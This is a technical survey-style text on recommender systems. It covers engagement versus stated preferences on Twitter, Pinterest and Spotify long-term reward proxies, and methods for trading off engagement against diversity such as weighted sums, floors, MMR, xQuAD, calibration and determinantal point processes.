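The audit by Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged each tweet's emotional tone and whether it was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

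The comparison with the chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. If somebody follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry tweets, and only the difference between the feeds comes from the ranking. In standard deviations of the chronological tweets, ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17).

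Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so the feed that increased time spent was also the one whose political tweets people said they wanted less.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets as wanted (1), indifferent (0) or unwanted (−1) and kept the ten highest-scoring, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one.

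This feed was also more agreeable to the reader's politics. The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A person who used this feed would get more of what they asked for and see fewer opposing views. At least for political content, then, a system that rewards stated satisfaction can't be relied on to show diverse viewpoints as well.

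This part of the study was exploratory, and 20 tweets is a small pool. The engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find some civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. Breaking ties by hostility instead of at random made the feed much less hostile towards the other side, and it no longer showed readers more from their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a ranking can pursue a second goal with little effect on the first.

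The result may also apply only to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may avoid other ethnic groups out of habit and political opponents on purpose. If so, ranking by stated preference would show them more from other ethnic groups but less from political opponents.

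### How Pinterest chose its proxy rewards

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched systematically for behaviour that predicts retention. They studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these users were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used what each user did on the day between these two periods to predict who would become active.

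They began with 174 measures of behaviour, such as saves, clicks and the variety of categories a person engaged with, and combined them to produce about a thousand. A useful proxy had to predict later returns, be measurable during the session or soon after, and improve predictions even when the model already included the other measures. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, it ranked the active one higher 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to screen candidate proxies for a live test, but not to predict what any one person will do.

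The researchers prepared the data in two ways. One compared each measure with the user's own past values. The other controlled for exposure by dividing each measure by the number of Pins the user saw that day, then subtracting the user's normal rate over the previous two weeks. Light browsing across many categories predicted that people would become active under the first method, but that they would not under the second. Saving Pins, moving from one Pin to related ones, and engaging deeply across several categories predicted more activity under both methods.

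Suppose a user normally sees 50 Pins and taps on Pins in five categories, and one day sees 200 Pins and taps on Pins in 12. The number of categories has more than doubled, mostly because the user scrolled for longer, but the rate has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06 per Pin seen. A user with an unusually high rate may be looking around without finding anything. But saving Pins in several categories suggests that the user found something in each.

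The reversal may be partly an artefact, because the number of categories can't keep growing as fast as the number of Pins. Longer visits therefore tend to lower the rate, and the same researchers found that they are followed by quicker returns. Deep engagement across categories would have the same problem, and its link with later activity did weaken from strong to medium after the adjustment. But the link stayed positive, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the contrast between deep and light variety. The study also screened only people who were barely using the service, and regular users may differ.

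Wang and colleagues turned these findings into three rewards. The first credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with less credit for later ones. The second penalises Pins that people open but leave almost immediately without doing anything further. These abandoned Pins are about as common as saves, so they give the system negative feedback far more often than hides and reports could.

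The penalty also shows how a proxy can fail. At first, the team counted every user's views as abandoned if they were shorter than one second. Totals for the home feed improved, but a longer measurement showed that less active users were gradually leaving. For them, views started to lead to further action at nearer half a second. When the team set separate cut-offs for less active and more active users, activity rose in both groups.

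The third reward is the one that bears most directly on diversity. It credits engagement with content outside a person's known interests. The system describes each item and each established interest by a list of numbers, and an item x counts as new for a user when

maxᵢ cos(eₓ, cᵢ) < 0.6

where eₓ is the item's list, cᵢ is the list for the user's i-th interest, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If a user engages with an item that passes this test, that example counts double in training. A new item that the user ignores earns nothing, so the reward doesn't favour variety for its own sake.

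The team tested the rewards on the home feed with 1.5% of Pinterest's total traffic for three to four weeks. The table shows the changes relative to the existing system.

| Reward | Sessions with a meaningful action | Time spent | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users up 0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Hides and reports fell |
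| Engagement with new interests | +0.1% | +0.15% | Users active in two or more areas of interest up 0.18% |

The reward for new interests also raised saves on the home feed by 0.42%. Jiang and colleagues at Pinterest report that deliberately diversifying recommendations had previously cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. The two results come from different experiments, but they fit the idea that variety reduces engagement less when the system learns which unfamiliar items people take up.

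The effects are small. If half of weekly users were active in two or more areas, a relative rise of 0.18% would bring the figure to 50.09%. Breadth is also measured per user, so the reported results don't show whether attention spread more evenly over the catalogue, since everybody could have discovered the same new hobby. Finally, the system can learn only from new items it happened to show.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

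Pinterest replaced the long-term outcome with early behaviour, whereas Spotify kept it as the goal and learned about it gradually. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's method for recommending podcasts that people would still be listening to over 60 days. Waiting for complete data on a new show would mean learning nothing about it for two months. Using first-day clicks would be faster, but would favour shows that people try once and drop.

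The method uses the full listening histories of older shows to learn how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, it updates its estimate as each day's data come in. Suppose older shows averaged 2 days of listening per person in the first week and 10 over 60 days, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8. A new show that averages 3 days in its first week, one standard deviation above the mean, then gets an estimate of 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 days. The standard deviation around the estimate shrinks from 5 to 3, ignoring the noise from a limited number of listeners.

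The system has to choose which shows to recommend while it is still learning about them, which statisticians call a bandit problem. It draws a plausible value for each show from the current estimate and recommends the show with the highest value. The value drawn for a show with a modest but uncertain estimate will sometimes be high, so a method designed to predict long-term listening also keeps giving new and unfamiliar podcasts some exposure.

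In a live test, Zhang and colleagues found that using the partial evidence helped significantly, and Spotify now uses the approach in its main recommender. How much it helps depends on how well early listening predicts later listening. If the two were unrelated, the system would learn no faster than one that waited the full 60 days. The estimates are also based on patterns from past shows, so a podcast that builds its audience unusually slowly may look like a failure for weeks.

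### Habit or welfare

Sixty days of listening and return visits to Pinterest are both behaviour, and people also return to things out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which people who stayed off social media, and who had presumably used it regularly before, were no less happy, and some were happier. A recommender trained on retention might therefore learn to build habits, and every measure in the Pinterest table could rise while users gained nothing.

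In the model with two sets of preferences, impulse can keep a person scrolling but considered preferences determine whether they open the app, so the decision to return is better evidence of welfare than anything they do during a session. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the preprint of the Twitter audit, describe a recommender by Agarwal and others that uses the timing of return visits to infer considered preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise advise platforms to track the number of users along with the length of sessions, because compulsive content can be expected to lengthen sessions and drive some people away. Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions passes this check, since time spent and weekly active users both rose.

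But the reply depends on people thinking before they open an app. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habit formation, which may play a major part in overuse. Notifications also bypass considered judgement, because they bring people in at a moment they didn't choose. When Pinterest applied its reward for deeper sessions to notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%, but that rise is harder to interpret as a gain in welfare than a similar one from the home feed. Retention is probably a better signal than session length, but it needs checking against evidence other than behaviour.

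A randomised test could separate the two explanations. One group would get the recommender trained on retention and the other would get the old one. Both would report whether their time was well spent and how much time they had intended to spend. If retention reflects welfare, the group that returns more should also be more satisfied, and its actual use should stay close to its intended use. If it reflects habit, returns would rise while satisfaction stayed flat or regret grew. The platform could also switch off notifications and autoplay for part of each group, or insert suggested breaks. People who value the service should mostly keep coming back, while habitual use should fall.

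Wang and colleagues list no satisfaction survey among their outcomes. Adding one to a test of that kind would be hard because the effects are so small. Suppose half of users say their time was well spent, and a new reward raises that share by a tenth of a percentage point. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change, a test would need about four million answers in each group. A convincing test would have to compare recommenders that differ much more than these did, or follow the same people long enough for small differences to add up.

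## Writing engagement and diversity into one objective

A team with a proxy for welfare and a measure of diversity still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In the two-item shop, giving the less appealing item half the views lost ten of the 50 clicks. A joint objective sets in advance when the recommender should accept such a loss.

### Three ways to combine the goals

Let E(L) be the engagement that a model predicts for a list L, and D(L) the list's diversity. The most common joint objective is a weighted sum:

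maximise E(L) + λ D(L)

The weight λ sets the value of diversity in units of engagement. If E counts expected clicks and D counts genres, a λ of 0.5 makes one more genre worth half a click. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that a weighted sum appeals to engineers because it is easy to debug and they can change the weights without retraining the prediction model. But few people can say how many clicks a genre is worth, and the effect of λ depends on the scale of the predictions. If a new model predicts twice as many clicks for every list, the old λ produces less variety.

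The designers can instead set a floor:

maximise E(L) subject to D(L) ≥ δ

With a diversity floor, designers set the minimum amount of diversity and accept whatever engagement is lost in meeting it. A floor suits cases where that minimum should never be traded for clicks, such as some coverage of each main party before an election. It is a poor choice when the last increase in diversity needed to reach the floor loses a lot of engagement and does little good, because the system must still make that increase.

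Which quantity the floor applies to matters as much as how high the floor is. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform shows each of 210 users one of three creators. Two groups of 100 users each get a utility of 0.9 from Creator 1. A group of ten gets 0.9 from Creator 2 but only 0.2 from Creator 1, and hardly anybody likes Creator 3. Ranking by relevance sends 200 users to Creator 1 and ten to Creator 2. But creators with less than about 10% of the views tend to leave, and once Creator 2 has left, the group of ten gets only 0.2 from Creator 1.

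A floor of 30 views per creator would almost certainly keep all three creators. Creator 2's extra 20 views reduce total utility by 10 units out of 189, because one of the large groups values Creator 2 at 0.4. Creator 3's 30 views reduce it by another 27, because those viewers get no utility from them. De Pasquale and colleagues also consider a floor that rises with the total utility a creator offers across all users. If each creator must get at least half a view per unit of that total, Creator 2 needs about 30 views and Creator 3 needs half a view on average. This reduces the loss from 37 units to about 10.

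This second floor relies on estimates of what users like, and models trained on logs can underestimate the appeal of creators few people have seen. The equal floor may also be worth its greater loss of engagement if Creator 3 is the only source of some political viewpoint.

A third kind of objective has no diversity term at all:

maximise V(L), the expected total value of the k best items in L

where k is the number of items the user will actually use. Variety enters the list only if it makes the best items better. This form fits cases where people want variety because the system is unsure what they are looking for. It doesn't protect creators or opposing views, which need a weight or a floor of their own.

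### Is the trade-off real?

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that part of the conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from how researchers measure accuracy.

Suppose someone is choosing one film to watch. They want genre A with probability 0.6 and genre B with probability 0.4, and any film of the right genre will do. A list of two genre A films (AA) contains 1.2 suitable films on average, while a list with one film from each genre (AB) always contains exactly 1. A recommender that maximises the expected number of suitable films will therefore show AA, even though AA satisfies this person only 60% of the time and AB always does. This objective gives full credit to the second genre A film, although the person will watch only one.

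In the general model, each user wants one type of item, and the value of any item of that type varies at random. If users consume everything on the list, the best list contains the items with the highest expected values. When the recommender can't distinguish between items of the same type, that list contains only the type the user most likely wants. If users consume only the best few items, each further item of the same type adds less value than the one before.

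How varied the list should be depends on how quickly the benefit of adding another film from the same genre shrinks. If film values follow an exponential distribution, with many modest films and a few excellent ones, the a-th film from a genre adds p/a to the expected value of the best film, where p is the probability that the user wants that genre. With probabilities of 0.6 for genre A and 0.4 for genre B, A films add 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and so on, and B films add 0.4, 0.2, 0.13 and so on. The ten largest additions come from six A films and four B films. The list therefore matches the user's mix of interests, as calibration would require, even though the objective has no calibration term.

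Other distributions lead to other mixes. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a few films from a genre will usually include one close to the maximum, so a long list should be about 55% A and 45% B. If exceptional films are much more common, it is worth including more films from the likelier genre. For example, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 gives a mix of 69% A and 31% B. In all these cases, maximising expected hits or total value would fill the list with A.

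Peng and colleagues also show that the less popular type of product can deserve more space. Suppose 90% of milk products satisfy a shopper who wants milk, but only 30% of ice creams satisfy a shopper who wants ice cream. If the aim is to give each shopper at least one satisfactory product, each type's share of a long shelf should be proportional to 1 / ln(1 / (1 − q)), where q is the chance that a product of that type satisfies a shopper who wants it. Ice cream gets about 87% of the shelf, even if far more shoppers want milk, because a few milk products are enough to satisfy nearly everyone who wants milk.

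Most of these theorems are about very long lists, but users can take more than one item. With evenly spread values, our two genres and a list of 100 films, the best mix is nearly the same whether the user takes one film or 41. The argument is weaker for an autoplay feed, where people may consume almost everything shown. There k is close to the length of the list, and the objective can produce a uniform feed even if people would tire of it. The objective also ignores collective diversity.

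Live services do find a trade-off when they measure engagement by clicks. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day test with about 400,000 users, in which diversified recommendations were more varied but got fewer clicks. Removing the personal relevance scores from the diversified version cut the click rate by a further 14% and raised diversity by only 2%. The number of clicks lost to variety therefore depends heavily on whether the unfamiliar items suit the person. The test doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because more people can find one thing they want even when the click rate falls.

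### What a floor costs on a social network

On a social network, one person's engagement changes what other people see. *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much engagement a platform would lose by guaranteeing every user some of every type of content.

In their model, tweets come in T types, and each user retweets each type with a fixed probability. At every step, users see retweets from the accounts they follow, plus tweets that the platform inserts, up to one per user. People who follow many accounts see only a fraction of each account's retweets. If xₜ lists how many tweets of type t each user sees, then

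next xₜ = Aₜ xₜ + bₜ

where the matrix Aₜ describes how retweets travel between users and bₜ lists the platform's insertions. Each round of retweeting is smaller than the last, so the numbers settle at xₜ = (I − Aₜ)⁻¹ bₜ, where I is the identity matrix.

Engagement is the expected number of retweets in this steady state. Diversity is the smallest amount of any type that any user sees, so a single user who never sees one type brings it down to zero. Both conditions on the insertions are linear, which makes the problem a linear programme, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves exactly:

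maximise Σ cₜᵢ bₜᵢ subject to Σₜ bₜᵢ ≤ 1 and xₜᵢ ≥ δ for every user i and type t

Here cₜᵢ is the total number of retweets across the network that result from inserting one tweet of type t into user i's feed. Without the floor, the platform maximises engagement by giving each user only the type with the highest c for that user. Any variety left in the feed then comes from the accounts the user follows.

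The main theorem limits the share of engagement that a floor can cost. If every user's average retweet probability over the types is at least α, and no probability exceeds β, the loss is at most

Tδ(1 − α/β)

When α is close to β, people share every type about equally readily, so variety reduces engagement only a little. With four types, a floor of 0.1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the loss is at most 4 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 16%. The loss also can't exceed (T − 1)δ, which is 30% here. This second limit is the smaller of the two when people share little besides their favourite type.

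The bound is tight, meaning that some network reaches it. In one such network, users follow nobody and retweet their favourite type with probability 0.5 and each of the other three with probability 0.23. Without a floor, each user produces 0.5 retweets per step. The floor forces the platform to devote 0.3 of its one insertion to the other types, which leaves 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.42 retweets, a loss of 16%. The theorem shows that no pattern of connections can make the loss larger, partly because retweets from followed accounts supply some of the required variety without using the platform's insertion.

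Baumann and colleagues then fitted the model to 2016 tweets by 7,284 people who tweeted about abortion and 3,975 who tweeted about gun control. They sorted the 2,000 most common hashtags into four types for abortion and five for gun control, according to which hashtags appeared together. To estimate retweet probabilities, they divided each user's retweets of a type by the number of tweets of that type the user could have seen.

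In the abortion data, a 5% loss of engagement allowed a floor of about 0.03, or one tweet of the least-seen type in every 33 the platform inserts. A 10% loss allowed a floor of about 0.07. For gun control, the floors were 0.025 and 0.04. The simple limit of (T − 1)δ puts the maximum losses for the abortion floors at 9% and 21%, so the actual losses were about half the worst case. When the researchers scaled up the retweet probabilities, the trade-off usually improved, and a 10% loss then allowed a floor of at least 0.10 for abortion.

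These are modest amounts of variety for a noticeable loss. Even the variety is uncertain. The five most common hashtags in one of the abortion types include both "prolife" and "prochoice", so a user could see plenty of that type without seeing the other side of the argument. The calculation is also too slow for a live feed, since solving for ten floors took about 30 hours.

### The Pareto frontier

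Solving the problem for a series of floors traces a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which neither goal can improve without some loss on the other. A system that isn't on the frontier could increase engagement or diversity without reducing the other. Choosing a point on the frontier, however, requires a judgement about the relative importance of engagement and diversity.

A weighted sum can't reach every point. Suppose a system can show one of three lists:

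| List | Engagement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 8 |

All three are on the frontier, since none is better than another on both engagement and diversity. With the objective E + λD, Q beats P only if λ is above 1.5, and beats R only if λ is below 0.75. No λ meets both conditions, so no weight selects Q. Maximizing engagement with a diversity floor of 4 does select Q, because the floor rules out P and Q has more engagement than R.

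On a graph, Q sits in a dent in the frontier. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and as that line moves in from outside, it touches P or R before it reaches Q. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that, in general, a weighted sum with positive weights always finds a point on the frontier, but it is guaranteed to be able to find every point only if the frontier has no dents.

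Another way to reach Q is to find each list's largest shortfall from the best available value on either goal, then choose the list where that shortfall is smallest. This method is named after the mathematician Chebyshev. P falls 6 short on diversity and R falls 6 short on engagement, but Q falls at most 4 short on either, so it is chosen. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that floors generally take more computing than weighted sums.

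The dent matters when every list has to be balanced. If the system showed P half the time and R the other half, engagement would average 7 and diversity 5, which looks better than Q. This works well if the aim is to give creators a fair share of views over a month. But half the lists would have a diversity of 2, and a reader who visits once may see only one of those. The linear programmes of Baumann and colleagues and of De Pasquale and colleagues allow such mixing, so their frontiers have no dents.

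### How services choose the weights

To trace a frontier on a live service, engineers need to know what happens under weights the service doesn't normally use. Zhou and colleagues at Pinterest assigned random weights to 1.25% of home feed requests. They used seven values for the weight on saves and seven for the weight on views of related Pins, which gave 49 combinations. They then trained a model on this traffic to predict, for a given request, how likely each combination was to produce at least one save and how likely it was to produce at least one view of a related Pin.

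A single parameter, α, then sets how much related views count compared with saves, and for each request the system picks the combination with the best blended prediction. Trying 25 values of α gives an estimated frontier between the two goals without retraining anything. The team tested three of these values for two weeks, each on 1% of home-feed traffic. Because both goals are forms of engagement, the experiment is evidence about the method, not about diversity.

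| Dial α | Saves, predicted | Saves, measured | Related views, predicted | Related views, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the three positions correctly but overstated the gains in related views. They were less reliable when the team chose a separate setting for each group of users. For the least active group, the balanced setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.12%, but saves fell by 1.42%. Live tests are therefore still needed, though an estimated frontier can narrow down the options to test.

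Choosing weights for each request also worked better than using one pair for everyone. Saves fell by 0.24% when all users got the average of the weights the system had chosen, whereas they rose by 0.12% when the system chose weights for each request.

YouTube's method starts from a different aim, which is to prevent losses with as little interference as possible. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, search for the smallest weights that keep every secondary metric above its floor:

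minimise Σ wᵢ² subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for each metric i

If a metric is already above its floor, its weight is zero. To estimate the effect of new weights, the system shows random pairs of videos to a small fraction of users and logs how they respond. For any trial weights, it computes which video in each pair would rank higher and averages the metric over those higher-ranked videos. It repeats this search for weights regularly, for example daily.

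In a live test, the engineers changed the ranking model in a way they knew would reduce one property of the recommended videos. The metric for that property fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight but by only 2.25% with the automatic search, which is closer to the 0.8% that routine retraining usually causes. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.82 with the results of 100 past experiments, which is much stronger evidence than a test of only three settings.

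The same method could protect diversity, but only at the level someone chooses. Setting the minimum at today's value would prevent further narrowing but wouldn't reverse the narrowing that has already happened. Someone still has to choose the level when tuning is automated. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose settings for several stages of a recommender, and live tests confirmed significant gains in the service's main metrics. If those metrics measure only engagement, automation will just speed up the search for settings that increase engagement.

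*Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* uses each user's responses to set a relevance weight between 0 (diversity alone) and 1 (relevance alone). Starting from 0.5, the weight settled at 0.18 on an artificial dataset but rose to 1.00 for a MovieLens user, which removed diversity from the objective. Predicted relevance for that user rose by 2.5%, and the diversity of the films the user was likely to enjoy fell by 1.3%.

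The test covered one user per dataset, and a model supplied the responses, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. But people who have seen little except hits may respond best to hits, and a weight learned only from their responses would then reduce variety for the people whose recommendations had narrowed most.

### Adjusting the weights as the system runs

A weight can also respond to how far the system has fallen behind a target. De Pasquale and colleagues treat this as a control problem, like a thermostat that heats more when the room is colder. Suppose a group of items should get ε views over T steps and has received s so far. At step t, the system ranks each item in the group by

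predicted relevance + γ max(0, ε(t − 1)/T − s)

where γ sets how strongly the system reacts. If new artists should get 100 views in ten hours, they should have 40 after four hours. If they have only 25 and γ is 0.01, each of their songs gets a boost of 0.15, so a song with a predicted relevance of 0.50 competes as if it had 0.65. Once the group has caught up, the boost disappears.

This rule began as a heuristic, but later work derived it from the problem of maximising relevance subject to a floor. The boost has the same role as λ in the weighted sum, except that the system keeps adjusting it until the floor is met, so designers don't need to guess the right weight in advance.

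The floor applies to the whole period, so the system can meet it with less loss of engagement. A news service can show most of its sports coverage at weekends, when more sports readers visit, instead of showing it to Monday's audience. This is harmless if the aim is exposure for sports writers, but a reader who comes only on Mondays may get no variety.

### A good compromise in a moving system

A point on the frontier is the best compromise given the predictions used to calculate it. Most of these methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Baumann and colleagues keep retweet probabilities constant, Peng and colleagues consider one list at a time, and Zhou and colleagues give future engagement no weight. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) is an exception, because its controller estimates people's opinions from their clicks and accounts for how its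 recommendations affect those opinions.

Retraining can also undo a joint objective, even when tastes never change. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time correction may fail because the feedback loop keeps running. In the two-item shop, A starts with 60% of the clicks and B with 40%, although shoppers like both equally. Suppose the shop ranks items by their share of clicks and adds a bonus of 0.3 to whichever is behind. B scores 0.7 against A's 0.6 and takes the top slot. If the shop introduces the same bonus one round later, when the shares are 77% and 23%, B scores only 0.53 against A's 0.77 and stays second, so the bonus has no effect and the gap keeps growing.

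A floor that guarantees B 30 of every 100 views would work at either time. But B would then get 15 of the 50 clicks in each round, and its share of all clicks would drift towards 30%. The floor limits the narrowing to a level the designers chose, but the model still learns from the log that shoppers prefer A.

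## Building a varied list from scored candidates

A joint objective can score any list, but there are too many possible lists to score them all. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 candidates, and a service usually has milliseconds to pick one. Most services therefore build the list greedily. They start with the best single item, then repeatedly add the item that most improves the list so far, until the list is full. The main algorithms differ in how they measure that improvement.

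### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) comes from document search. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, imagine a reporter who searches for airline disasters and gets more than 30 articles in a row about the same crash. All of them are relevant, but each is less useful than the last. At every step, MMR picks the candidate i with the highest value of

λ rel(i) − (1 − λ) max sim(i, j)

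where rel(i) is the item's relevance and the maximum runs over the items j already on the list.

Suppose a1 and a2 are similar thrillers and b1 is a comedy. Their relevance scores are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and a1 has a similarity of 0.9 to a2 and 0.1 to b1. The list starts empty, so the first pick is the most relevant item, a1. At λ = 0.7, a2 then scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 and b1 scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the comedy comes second. The other thriller would come second only if λ were above about 0.84.

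As with any weighted sum, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the predictions, which can differ between users. If someone else's scores were a tenth as large, the second thriller would need a λ above about 0.98. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe this problem at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, in *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation*. They addressed it by standardising the relevance scores within each request before adding the diversity term.

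MMR also bases its deduction only on the most similar item already on the list, so a new thriller loses the same amount whether the list holds one thriller or five.

Goldstein and Carbonell tried the method on five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over ranking by relevance alone for their last search. The fifth liked the way relevance ranking grouped similar stories. Five people are too few to show which is better, but their comments suggest that variety helps most when someone is still looking for a topic.

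### Covering categories with xQuAD

MMR needs a similarity score for each pair of items, whereas xQuAD needs only categories. It picks the item with the highest value of

(1 − w) rel(i) + w Σ p(c) cov(i, c) Π (1 − cov(j, c))

The sum runs over categories c, and the product runs over the items j already on the list. p(c) is the category's share of the user's history, and cov(i, c) measures from 0 to 1 how well item i covers the category. The product shrinks as the list covers a category better, so items get a larger bonus for covering categories the list still lacks.

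*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) applies xQuAD to popularity bias in simulations of repeated retraining. It divides items into two categories, the "short head", which is the smallest set of popular items that together account for 80% of transactions, and the "long tail", which is everything else.

Suppose 30% of a listener's history is long tail and their list starts with a hit. In the simplest version, each song covers its own category completely, so another hit gets no bonus. With w = 0.5, a second hit with a relevance of 0.85 scores 0.425, while a long-tail song with a relevance of 0.60 scores 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 and takes second place. The list then covers both categories, so no song gets a bonus and the remaining places are filled by relevance alone. With coverage values below 1, the bonus shrinks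 more gradually.

For a listener whose history is only 5% long tail, the same song would score 0.325 and lose to the hit. People whose past recommendations were almost all hits therefore get the least help. The method also treats all long-tail items alike, so the extra exposure can go to a few songs just outside the short head.

### Calibrating to a person's past

A list can cover every category and still get the proportions wrong. *Calibrated Recommendations*, a 2018 paper by Harald Steck of Netflix, proposed calibration to address this. Steck's example is a viewer who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. In the MovieLens data, the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance film is a more likely choice than the top action film, and the most accurate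 list of ten is all romance.

Calibration instead maximises

(1 − λ) Σ s(i) − λ KL(p‖q)

where s(i) is an item's predicted score and KL is the Kullback-Leibler distance between the genre mix p of the history and the mix q of the list. With Steck's small correction to keep the distance finite, ten romance films are 1.13 away from this viewer's history. Swapping in one action film cuts the distance to 0.15, a second cuts it to 0.03, and a third brings it to zero. The first action film can therefore displace a much more relevant romance film, but the third can displace only one that is barely better.

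Steck tested this on the records of about 140,000 MovieLens users. At λ = 0.5, the average distance for a list of ten fell from 0.68 to 0.27. Recall, the share of films held back from the training data that reappear in the list, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. At λ = 0.99, the distance was 0.05, but recall dropped to 0.090.

Short lists can't match a user's history exactly. *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) gives the example of a profile split 60%, 30% and 10% among three interests. To match it, a list of five would need 3, 1.5 and 0.5 items. The Kullback-Leibler distance is smaller for a 3–1–1 split than for 3–2–0, so calibration tends to keep an item for the smallest interest.

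A more serious limit is that the feedback loop may already have narrowed the history. In the shop with two equally appealing items, A had 78% of the clicks after two rounds. Calibrating to that record would divide views in proportion to past clicks, which would stop the gap from growing but keep A's share at 78%. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* adds that calibration can even reduce diversity for someone whose history has a single theme.

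Steck acknowledges that calibrated recommendations may keep people in a filter bubble, and proposes a different target:

β p₀ + (1 − β) p

where p₀ gives every genre some weight, for instance an equal share. With β = 0.2 and equal shares, A's target in the shop would be 72%, and its share of all clicks would fall to 76% after one round. But because all the old clicks still count, it would take about 80 rounds to halve A's excess over 50%. Steck recommends this extension for practical use but left it out of the experiments.

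Giving recent behaviour more weight would speed up the correction, and it also helps when tastes change. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers before moving on to historical novels and then science fiction. A list calibrated to all ten years would look outdated to her. However, interests that the recommender has recently stopped serving will also fade from the target.

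### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a set of items as a whole. Physicists first used it to describe particles that repel one another. In recommendation it starts from a matrix with the entries

Lᵢⱼ = rᵢ rⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where rᵢ is the quality, or relevance, of item i and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between i and j. The score of a set is the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two items this is r₁² r₂² (1 − S²). The two thrillers score 0.90² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.11, while the thriller and the comedy score 0.90² × 0.70² × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.39.

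Each item can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its relevance, with the arrows of similar items pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume that the arrows span, so it is large when the arrows are long and point in very different directions.

The determinant can reflect redundancy that comparisons between pairs miss. Suppose a list has a romance and a comedy with nothing in common. One candidate, a romantic comedy, has a similarity of 0.7 to both. The other, a war romance, has a similarity of 0.7 to the romance and 0 to the comedy. MMR deducts the same amount from each candidate. If every item has a relevance score of 1, the determinant is 0.02 with the romantic comedy and 0.51 with the war romance, because the list already contains almost everything the romantic comedy offers.

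The basic form has no setting for the balance between relevance and diversity. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, add one by maximising

θ Σ rᵢ + (1 − θ) log det(S)

On the three films, the second thriller would beat the comedy only if θ were above about 0.92.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so Chen, Zhang and Zhou also build the list greedily. Their algorithm reuses earlier calculations at each step, which reduces the number of operations needed to choose N items from M candidates to the order of N²M. On Netflix ratings, choosing 20 films from a typical pool of 735 took 0.73 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 0.23 for MMR. Two other methods, which measured diversity by entropy and by coverage, took 201 and 120 milliseconds.

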